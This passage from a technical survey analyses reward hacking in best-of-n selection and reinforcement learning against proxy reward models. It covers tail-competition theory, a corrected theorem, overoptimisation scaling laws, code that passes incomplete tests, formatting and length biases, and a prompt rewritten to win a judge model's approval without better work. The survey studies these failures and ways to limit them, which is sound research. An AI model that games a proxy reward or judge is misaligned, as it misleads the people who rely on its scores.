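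That bound limits how fast the score can grow, but it doesn't guarantee that the true reward grows too. An error density proportional to exp(−√|e|) meets the sub-Weibull condition. With this density, in the example with good and bad outputs, the odds that an output with a high score s is good are exp(√s − √(s − 1)). These odds tend to 1 as s grows, so the gain from selection still vanishes, though more slowly.

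If the reward model's errors are independent and come from the same distribution for every output, best-of-n never has a lower expected true reward than a single draw from the base model. This is because a candidate with a higher true reward is always at least as likely to be selected as one with a lower true reward. Drawing too many samples can still lose the gain from a smaller n, but selection can do worse than no selection only if the errors depend on the quality of the output.

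### Errors concentrated among bad outputs

In the four-output example, the reward model's one large error is on D, the worst output. The curve g is 0.1 over the lowest 9% of quantiles (C), 0.5 over the next 60% (A), 0.9 over the next 30% (B) and 0 over the top 1% (D). As n grows, all the weight moves to the top 1%, and the expected true reward approaches 0.

This kind of error is more plausible than independent noise. A fluent answer with invented details may score well because of those details, and a reward model trained on people's choices learns to reward whatever fooled them. The base model also produces many kinds of bad answers, so even if the reward model scores most of them low, the few it overrates can easily rank first.

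The point at which more samples become harmful also depends on how common the overrated output is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact expected true reward of best-of-n for a small set of outputs, using two different proxies and n up to 4,096. A single draw has an expected true reward of 0.3085. With the first proxy, the expected true reward rises to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on one overrated output. The second proxy makes its largest positive error on an output that is already common, and the expected true reward falls from the start.

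### The best correct answer against the best wrong answer

When each answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) builds a theory on this fact. If the base model is right with probability p, a batch of n answers contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Each group has its own distribution of scores, and for large n only the upper tails of the two distributions matter.

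The first extra sample depends on something else, the reward model's accuracy on pairs. Let a be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With two draws, the batch contains one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), so the accuracy S₂ of best-of-2 differs from the accuracy S₁ of a single draw by

S₂ − S₁ = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

Drawing a second sample helps if a, the probability that the reward model picks the better of two random samples, is above one half. This condition doesn't constrain the upper tails of the reward scores, where the selected sample usually falls when the number of samples n is large. A reward model can therefore pass every test on random pairs and still fail at large n.

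Normal distributions make the contrast explicit. Let the scores of correct and wrong answers have means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Then a is above one half exactly when μ_c is above μ_w. The highest of m normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m), so as n grows the spread eventually outweighs any difference in means, and also any difference in how many answers each group has. This gives four possible patterns:

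| Second sample | Accuracy as n grows | Pattern | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Tends to 1 | Steady improvement | μ_c > μ_w and σ_c ≥ σ_w |
| Hurts | Tends to 1 | Decline, then recovery | μ_c < μ_w and σ_c > σ_w |
| Helps | Tends to 0 | Improvement, then decline | μ_c > μ_w and σ_c < σ_w |
| Hurts | Tends to 0 | Steady decline | μ_c < μ_w and σ_c ≤ σ_w |

When scores are normally distributed, reward hacking occurs if correct answers have the higher mean score but wrong answers have the larger spread. With equal spreads, the model reduces to the harmless case of independent normal errors. Yano and colleagues extend this classification to most continuous distributions using extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many draws. They point out that heavy-tailed scores are not a problem by themselves, because more samples keep helping if the correct answers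 have the heavier upper tail.

The two maxima are about equal when μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n). Solving for n gives the crossover scale

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

The value of n* is very sensitive to the spread gap. With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 23 when the spread gap is 0.4 and about 270,000 when it is 0.2. Two reward models that look almost the same on a few hundred labelled answers could therefore behave very differently at n = 1,000.

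Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order estimate of the n at which the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best correct answer's, which is different from the n with the highest accuracy. For example, suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, and scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4 for wrong ones. The formula gives n* = 23, but numerical integration shows that accuracy peaks at 67% at about n = 8. Accuracy is still about 65% at n = 23, and it doesn't drop below the 50% of a single draw until n is around 240. The formula leaves out the proportion of correct answers and uses an approximation to the maximum score that is poor for small batches. In this case, stopping at n* would lower accuracy by only 2 points, since accuracy changes slowly around its peak.

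Even when the correct answers have the stronger tail, an imperfect reward model's failure rate falls slowly as n grows. A perfect selector fails only if all n answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If an imperfect model's scores are normal and σ_c is above σ_w, its failure rate falls roughly as a power of n instead of exponentially. If the spreads are equal, it falls more slowly than any power. For example, with equal spreads, if half the answers are correct and their mean score is 1 standard deviation higher, the failure rate is about 3% at n = 1,000 and about 0.5% at n = 1,000,000.

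### Tests on real reward scores

Yano and colleagues first simulated normal scores and found all four patterns where the theory predicts them, with accuracy in the hacking case peaking near n*. Because the scores were normal by construction, these simulations check the algebra but not whether real reward models meet the conditions.

For that, they used an existing collection of language model answers to problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming, with 10,000 answers per problem and 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. They scored all the answers with six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2. They give summary statistics for three combinations of dataset and language model, which makes 18 cases across the six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16.

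Problem by problem, 70.76% of cases met the Gaussian condition for reward hacking. Taken literally, this means that for most problems accuracy should eventually go to zero. But average accuracy over all problems kept rising up to n = 8,192 for each of the four reward models with full results:

| Reward model | Accuracy at n = 32 | Accuracy at n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% |
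| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RewardBench 2) | 31.5% | 34.3% |

Accuracy fell sharply on the problems that Yano and colleagues class as hacking cases, for example from 15.8% to 3.7% with the smallest Skywork model. The overall average doesn't show this decline because gains on other problems outweigh it. They also report that hacking was especially frequent with RAMO, another of the six models.

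One likely reason so many problems meet the condition without an overall decline is that the crossover, n*, can lie far beyond 8,192 samples. A small difference in spread is enough to meet the condition, but it makes n* very large.

Variance measures both tails of the score distribution, but best-of-n selects only from the upper one. On school mathematics problems, the scores of wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail under all six reward models. Much of the extra spread therefore came from wrong answers with very low scores, which best-of-n would never select.

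The normal distribution is also a mediocre description of the scores. On competition mathematics problems answered by Pythia-12B, a normal fit to RAMO's scores passed a standard goodness-of-fit test 47% of the time for correct answers and about 5% for wrong ones. Skewed distributions fit better. This hardly affects the idea of competing tails, but it weakens any prediction that uses the Gaussian formula for n*. The theory explains how hacking arises more convincingly than it predicts when hacking starts on a particular problem.

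### How often the true reward can change direction

The tail-competition theory allows accuracy to rise and then fall, or to fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues state a more general theorem that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If the theorem is true, a designer who saw the true reward rise and then fall would know that it would never recover.

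The theorem treats the true reward as a function of the proxy's quantile, and requires this function to be bounded and non-negative. Raising the selection method's setting must also shift probability consistently towards higher quantiles, and the rate at which the log-density changes with the setting must increase with the quantile. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson meet both conditions. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as the setting increases: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or fall from the start.

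The theorem is false as stated, however. Suppose the true reward at quantile u is

g(u) = 0.5 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 2u¹⁰⁰

This function is smooth, bounded and positive, so it meets every condition. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), which gives an expected true reward of

0.5 + n/(n + 1) − 2n/(n + 10) + 2n/(n + 100)

The true reward rises from 0.84 at n = 1 to 0.87 at n = 2, falls to 0.43 at n = 29, then climbs to 1.34 at n = 1,000. The reward model in this example overrates a group of mediocre outputs near the top of its ranking but scores the very best ones correctly. A designer who stopped at n = 2 because the true reward falls after that would miss the larger gain at n = 1,000.

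The proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often an average can change sign when only the weights change and the function being averaged stays fixed, but the proof applies it to a function that changes with n.

However, if g changes direction at most once, so does the expected true reward as n grows. For any level c, g(u) − c then changes sign at most twice, so Karlin's theorem implies that the expected true reward crosses that level at most twice. A curve that changed direction twice would cross some level three times. The four-output example meets this condition because g rises from C to A to B and then drops at D. Its expected true reward has a single peak, at n = 8.

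The test that Khalaf and colleagues propose for distinguishing the four cases also fails. It uses the slope of g at the lowest and highest quantiles, and predicts reward hacking if g rises at the bottom and falls at the top. The function 5 + u − 5u² has this shape, but its expected value under best-of-n is 3.83 at n = 1, 3.17 at n = 2 and lower still after that, so there is no initial rise. The behaviour of g among the worst outputs is weak evidence about the effect of a second sample, which helps exactly when the true reward is positively correlated with the quantile. As n grows, the expected true reward tends to the value of g at the highest quantile, if g is continuous there.

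Two outputs with the same score can differ greatly in true reward, but best-of-n selects by ranking alone, so its expected result depends only on the average true reward at each quantile. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates this kind of average curve from a fixed pool of candidates, and the estimate stays the same if the scores are rescaled without changing their order. The average does hide the risk on any single prompt. If outputs at the top quantile are excellent half the time and dangerous half the time, g gives only the midpoint.

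Averaging over prompts is a more serious problem for the single-turning-point result. Each prompt has its own curve, and a reward model may be right about the best outputs on some prompts and badly wrong on others. Even if every prompt's curve turns only once, their average can turn several times. A single peak in the average over a dataset is evidence about that dataset as a whole, but most of the individual prompts may peak at a different number of samples.

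Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but this name overstates the result even where the theorem holds. Steady improvement is one of the four cases, and independent normal errors produce it for every n. The corrected theorem establishes the shape of the curve for a certain class of reward errors, but gives no reason to expect a decline. One of their experiments produced a decline by design, because they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose among the top-scoring responses. Measurement is needed to determine whether trained reward models have such errors.

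### When selection errors still go to zero

More optimistic results come from Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, who compare reranking to sending a message several times over a noisy channel. Each candidate is unacceptable with probability ε, and they ask when the chance of returning an unacceptable one goes to zero as the number of candidates n grows. They describe a reranker by the probability that it returns the j-th best candidate on the list:

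| Reranker | Chance of returning the j-th best candidate | Error for large n |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 for the best, 0 for the rest | εⁿ |
| Random | 1/n | ε |
| Mallows | Proportional to q^(j−1), with q below 1 | Falls to 0 exponentially |
| Zipf-Mandelbrot | Proportional to (a + j)^(−b), with b above 1 | Falls to 0 more slowly |
| Linear | Proportional to n − j + 1 | About ε² |

For the Mallows reranker, the error is

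([q(1 − ε) + ε]ⁿ − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ)

With ε = 0.3 and q = 0.5, this reranker returns the best candidate only about half the time, but having 10 candidates instead of a single draw reduces the error from 30% to 1.2%. This is because most of its choices are among the top few candidates, however long the list is, and on a long list those are almost certainly acceptable.

The linear reranker also prefers better candidates to worse ones, but its error levels off at about 9% when ε = 0.3. As the list grows, its choices spread out in proportion, so a fixed share still falls in the bottom 30%. Adding candidates therefore can't be relied on to remove errors when the reranker is only better than random.

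These results assume that the candidates are independent, but samples from one model often share a misunderstanding of the prompt. Farinhas and colleagues represent this by letting the probability of an unacceptable answer vary from case to case according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Even a perfect reranker's error then falls only as n^(−β). In their code-generation experiment the fitted β was 0.309, so ten times as many samples would roughly halve the error. They also prove that if a reranker's error goes to zero for independent candidates, it also goes to zero under this kind of dependence, provided that cases where the model can never produce an acceptable answer have probability zero.

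The guarantee does not cover the kind of reward model that causes hacking. Every model it covers is at least as likely to rank a better candidate first as a worse one. This condition fails when the reward model overrates a particular kind of bad answer. In the four-output example at n = 64, the batch almost always contains B, the best output, but best-of-n returns D, the worst, 47% of the time. No reranker in the table behaves this way, and adding candidates makes the problem worse.

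Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to tell in advance whether their models fit a given reranker, and that the guarantees may require a very large number of candidates. They tested the models on code generation and medical translation, with up to 200 candidates per problem, and found a reasonable fit. But the fitted exponent b was about 1.001 for majority voting on code and for a learned quality score in translation, barely above the minimum of 1 that their proof requires. For rerankers so close to this minimum, the error may approach zero only when the number of candidates is too large to generate in practice.

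## Measured effects of selection on output quality

In theory, the true reward can rise, fall or do both as the number of samples n grows, so only experiments can show what happens with trained reward models. These experiments must measure quality at several values of n, independently of the reward model that selects the outputs. Researchers have measured quality using human judges, problems with checkable answers, and larger reward models.

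### Human judges and answer keys

Stiennon and colleagues had people compare best-of-n summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. The rate at which people preferred the best-of-n summaries peaked at a smaller n, and at a substantially lower level, when selection used ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, than when it used their reward models. Reinforcement learning against an early version of the reward model failed more clearly. People liked the summaries more at first and then less as training continued, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

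Nakano and colleagues tested best-of-64 on long answers to questions from Reddit. People preferred the selected answers to single answers from the same 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time, and to answers written by human demonstrators 56% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward beat the single answers only 58% of the time. One possible reason they give for the gap is that much of the reward model's training data came from best-of-n answers, which may have made it harder to exploit by selection than by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little to selection alone.

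Cobbe and colleagues could measure correctness exactly because each school mathematics problem has a known answer. Using a verifier to select among 100 samples per problem raised the accuracy of their 175-billion-parameter model from about 33% to 55%. They then tested a 6-billion-parameter model with up to 3,200 samples per problem. Accuracy improved up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, which they attribute to rare wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. This is an early measurement of reward hacking by selection alone, although the loss came only after a large gain.

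### A larger reward model as the judge

To trace whole curves, Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to label comparisons. They generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for validation. They trained the proxy reward models on the rest and ran best-of-n on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model.

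An estimator from *WebGPT* avoids wasting samples on a new batch for every value of n by averaging over all subsets of size n from one large pool. If the pool's N answers are ranked from lowest to highest proxy reward, the answer in position i is the highest-ranked in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. That fraction is the answer's weight. In a pool of four with n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the weighted average of the gold scores estimates the gold reward of best-of-2. The estimate is noisiest when n is close to N, because nearly all the weight then falls on a few answers.

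The average gold reward, measured from the base model's average, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. It predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence for the form than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

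The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak is at 3 nats, which corresponds to about 54 samples, the gain is 95% of its maximum at n = 16, 84% at n = 1,000, and zero at around n = 440,000. A designer can therefore choose an n far from the best one and lose little quality on average over many prompts, though extra samples still take more computation.

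Larger reward models did better. With the amount of data held constant, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters, and β fell. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as an improvement in robustness. They think most of the decline in true reward comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores become unreliable. Independent, normally distributed errors alone can't explain the results, because the true reward would then keep rising.

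More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Extra passes over the same data made little difference. Averaged across model sizes, validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both models, so a better base model did not by itself make it safer to select with the reward model.

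### Selection compared with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also optimised the same rewards by reinforcement learning, and fitted a different curve:

R = d(α − β log d)

The fit can't hold near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

As KL divergence from the base model increased, reinforcement learning improved the gold reward more slowly than best-of-n did, and also damaged it more slowly. Best-of-n stays close to the base model because its divergence grows with log n, whereas under reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

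At equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward seems the more useful scale for comparing them because both methods increase it directly.

Adding an explicit KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

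The same rise and fall in quality appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters directly on preference pairs, using three training methods and seven strengths of KL control. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and with loose KL control they often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula and the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, both fitted these win rates well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

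### How much selection the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward should scale as

√min(log M, K)

Their argument uses a simplified model with a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The M comparisons involve pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. A selection rule sees the comparisons and picks a suitable response. They prove that its average gain over the base model is at most

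σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the minimum has its own short proof. For K, note that the base model's choice doesn't depend on the rewards, so under the base model the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality bounds the average of a function under one distribution by the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the log of the function's average exponential under that second one. Applying it to t(R − μ) gives

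gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit holds however good the reward model is.

The comparison data limit how much selection can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about the rest, so choosing any of the rest gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected lead over the mean of the best suitable response among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Label noise can't raise this limit.

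To show that the rate is achievable, Aouad and colleagues rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, which uses all M comparisons. They then draw a random batch of up to about e^K suitable responses from this group and return the highest-ranked one. This is essentially best-of-n and guarantees a gain of order σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}.

The researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For testing, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts, ran best-of-n on them, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

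For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak as the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000. A line in √M explained 80.3%, and a line in M explained 57.1%. Ten times as much data therefore raises the peak only modestly. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 11%. The close fit also makes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons, like the one Gao and colleagues found, unlikely here. The difference may be that Aouad and colleagues' reward models started from much stronger pretrained models.

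The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Log M only ranges from 6.4 to 12.6 here, and its square root is close to a straight line over that range. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than its square root did (95.4% against 95.1%). The square root does fit the larger proxies better when the labels are noiseless. The 97% to 99% fit claimed in the abstract also holds only for noiseless labels, since the fit drops as low as 94.7% with noisy ones.

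### Plateau or decline, and the choice of n

The bound plateaus once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). An upper bound can't rule out a decline in true reward, but the construction that achieves the rate does rule one out in its own setting. The reward model there assigns each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so the average proxy reward equals the average true reward under every selection rule. A larger budget therefore can't make the best rule worse.

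Aouad and colleagues say that a KL budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimisation, but in their theorem the excess budget has no effect. Quality would decline only if the reward model made systematic mistakes, which their theory doesn't include. Their fits don't test for a decline either, because they use only the peak of each curve.

For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the bound stops rising at n of about 5.4pM, and ten times as much data would justify up to ten times as many samples. The guaranteed gain, however, stops growing at n of about 3.8p√M, which would justify only about three times as many. With a million comparisons and p = 0.005, the bound stops rising at about 27,000 samples and the guaranteed gain stops growing at about 18.

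The value of p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, is also unknown because nobody has measured it. The largest n in the experiments was 8,192, which corresponds to 8 nats. If p were close to 1, this limit would have stopped the peak from improving beyond about 1,500 comparisons. The peak kept improving up to 300,000 comparisons, so if the formula is right, p was at most about 0.005. A designer can use the formula to guess how the best n changes as data accumulates, but has to find the starting value by measuring quality at several values of n.

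### Code and incomplete tests

Programmers often select code by sampling programs until one passes a set of tests. The test result is a binary proxy reward, and it is wrong when a faulty program passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied this error on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They selected programs with the original tests, then used much larger test suites to check whether those programs were correct.

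Suppose that correct programs always pass the tests, and that each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p and is wrong but passes with probability q. The first program to pass is then correct with probability p/(p + q). More attempts raise the chance that some program passes but don't change this ratio, so accuracy levels off at p/(p + q).

Accuracy never falls here, because the system stops at the first pass and has no score by which to prefer one passing program to another. The harm appears when a wrong program costs more than no program. Take made-up numbers in which half the problems are easy (p = 0.5, q = 0.02) and half are hard (p = 0.01, q = 0.05):

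| Maximum attempts | Correct program | Wrong program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.5% | 22.0 |
| 4 | 47.4% | 11.0% | 36.4 |
| 8 | 51.2% | 18.2% | 33.0 |
| Unlimited | 56.4% | 43.6% | 12.8 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is 4 attempts. By then the system has solved most of the easy problems, and further attempts mainly produce wrong programs for the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit could be below 10 under realistic assumptions about the harm from wrong programs.

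Weaker models also had more wrong programs among those that passed, so a weak model with unlimited attempts couldn't always match a single attempt by a strong one. The wrong programs that passed tended to be worse in other ways too, such as following coding conventions less well.

### What overrated outputs look like

Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a reward model with only 12 million parameters:

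| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, the sponge, is selected at n = 10, but at larger n the selected answers are fluent, confident and wrong. These later answers are full sentences that sound like explanations, which may be why the small reward model scored them highly. The gold model also wrongly scores the pothole above the sponge. Even the "true" reward in these experiments partly measures how right an answer sounds, and the measured curves leave out any harm from flaws the two models share.

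Length is the best-documented bias. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments, optimised models gave very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smaller models learned preferences that followed length much more closely than those of their larger models. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the decline in quality, so length can't be the only exploitable feature.

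Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that human judges, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favored lists, bold text, links and emojis. Biased data amounting to less than 1% of a reward model's training set was enough to give the model a strong formatting bias, which best-of-n selection then exploited.

Outputs that the reward model overrates can be stranger after reinforcement learning than under best-of-n selection. After heavy reinforcement learning, one of Stiennon and colleagues' models summarised a post about putting off gymnastics as a misspelled, profane complaint that ended in a plea. A base model trained on ordinary summaries would almost never write that, and best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely. Selection therefore tends to return errors that look like normal answers, which are probably harder for a reader to notice.

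### Hacking through samples, weights and prompts

A system can also raise a proxy reward by rewriting the instructions it gives the language model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares this method with selection and with changes to the model's weights. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judging model approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judging model favored, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

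In the paper's small exact calculation, the true reward under best-of-n rose from 0.31 to 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. The calculation also covers training the weights and prompting. It represents training the weights by the tilted distribution, and prompting by a family of distributions that can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount.

When the reward model overrates rare outputs, the tilted distribution's true reward peaks at 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the largest λ tested. The prompt family ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on the worst output. This limit doesn't help when the reward model overrates an output that is already common, and the prompt family's true reward then falls to 0.04.

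These numbers come from invented distributions, and real prompts may behave differently. Still, they show that no method is safest for every kind of reward error. The more practical difference between the methods is how long their effects last. Best-of-n affects one response at a time, and switching it off restores the base model. A bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every later input, but people can read and remove it. Bad behavior trained into the weights is just as widespread and much harder to find.

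### Whether reward benchmarks predict selection quality

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on benchmark pairs, where one response is known to be better. In theory, accuracy on random pairs determines only whether a second sample helps, while the effect of selecting from many samples depends on the outputs the reward model scores highest. The experimental evidence is mixed.

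Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to selection, whether that loss came from model size or from the amount of training data. Their results at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. Their proxy reward models all learned from one gold model, and the answers used for validation were of the same kind as those used for selection. These conditions are the most favorable for a link between validation loss and robustness. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among trained models of the same size, there was almost no link between how accurately a model ranked preference pairs and how good its own outputs were.

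In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small linear layers on top of a frozen vision-language model to score a real caption above an altered copy of it. They used these reward models to select the best of 16 responses on image captioning and on questions about images. Higher benchmark accuracy predicted neither larger nor smaller improvements in the selected responses.

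On a set of hard questions, the reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter network chose correct answers 3.6 percentage points more often than the one built on an 8-billion-parameter network, although it scored lower on the benchmarks. The smaller model beat a majority vote among the 16 answers by 10.8 points, and the larger one beat it by 7.2. On standard mathematics and knowledge questions, where the most common answer was usually right, the majority vote was more accurate than either model. Whether a reward model beat the vote depended more on how reliable the majority was than on the model's benchmark score.

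A later reward model was trained on the language model's own outputs, with automatic checks labeling the successes and failures. It scored 61.5% accuracy on the VL-RewardBench benchmark, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the two earlier reward models. Yet it cut the rate of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 points compared with ordinary decoding, and the earlier models had not produced that reduction. Because the same kind of check supplied both the training labels and the final measure, the result shows that fewer absent objects were mentioned but doesn't establish that the captions were better in general.

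Selection by a poorly matched reward model can be worse than choosing at random. When Li and colleagues used the small caption-trained model to choose among 12 generated images, the pass rate on an automatic check was 6.5 points lower than with random choice. With a larger reward model trained on checked images, the pass rate was 5.4 points higher than random.

Li and colleagues also cite a contrary result from earlier work on models that judge responses by writing out a verdict. It found a correlation above 0.9 between accuracy on VL-RewardBench and accuracy after best-of-n selection on a set of exam questions. A benchmark may well be informative when its pairs resemble the choices the reward model will face. Part of another benchmark that Li and colleagues used mostly measured length. The 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of the same method scored 99.8% and 18.7% on it,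 because one had learned to favor longer responses and the other shorter ones. The safest test is to sample from the language model that will be used and check the quality of the responses the reward model picks.

### Scoring the winner with the scores that chose it

A test of selection overstates quality on average if it reports the winning score as the winner's quality. This is the winner's curse, and some of the excess can be noise. For example, many systems use a language model as the judge, and it may score the same response differently on different calls. Suppose 8 responses are equally good and the judge's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score is then 1.42 points above the true value on average, and with 64 responses it is 2.34 points above, even though selection has not improved quality.

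The remedy is to evaluate the winner with scores that weren't used to choose it. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives a method for doing this when each response already has k independent scores. The method leaves out one score per response, picks the winner by the average of the other k − 1, and records the winner's left-out score. It repeats this with each score left out in turn and averages the recorded scores. In a simulation with 8 responses and 4 scores per response, choosing by one score and evaluating with the other three, in rotation, gave a typical error of 0.24, compared with 0.85 when the same score was used for both.

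The holdout result describes a system that selects with k − 1 scores. Shah and Li prove that when the system selects with all k, no formula using only those k scores is unbiased for every possible judge. With two responses and scores of 0 or 1, the average of any such formula is a polynomial of degree at most k in each response's mean score. The quantity to estimate has degree k + 1 because it uses k scores to choose the winner and one more to evaluate it. Scoring the winner one more time removes the bias.

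Removing the bias can make the estimate less accurate. With normally distributed noise, the worst-case squared error of an unbiased estimate shrinks only as 1/√k when the system selects with k − 1 scores, while a biased estimate can achieve 1/k. In many of the simulated cases, reporting the winner's average score was slightly more accurate than using the holdout estimate. The method also requires repeated scores to be independent. In a simulation where the noise in repeated scores had a correlation of 0.4, the holdout estimate was too high by about a third of the noise's standard deviation.

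Scoring a response again with the same judge corrects only for noise. If a deterministic reward model overrates a response, it will overrate it by the same amount the second time, so detecting this error takes a different judge, such as a person, an answer key or a gold model. Even with a different judge, choosing the best n and reporting quality at that n on the same prompts reintroduces a milder form of the bias. Aouad and colleagues do this when they take the highest point of each curve over their 128 test prompts. The effect is probably small there, since neighbouring values of n share most of their samples, but a separate set of prompts would avoid it.

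## Methods that limit reward hacking during selection

Drawing fewer samples is the simplest protection against reward hacking, but it also reduces the chance of finding a rare good answer. Researchers have therefore tried to correct the reward estimate, to favor responses that resemble the rest of the batch, and to determine how strongly they can select for reward before reward hacking becomes a problem.

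### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores every response with several reward models, which usually differ in their random starting points or training data. The system then ranks the responses by their average score, by their lowest score, or by the average minus a multiple of the spread between the models' scores. The last two options are pessimistic, since they give a response less than its average score when the models' scores for it differ.

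Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help reduce overoptimization. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) cites a second 2023 study, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

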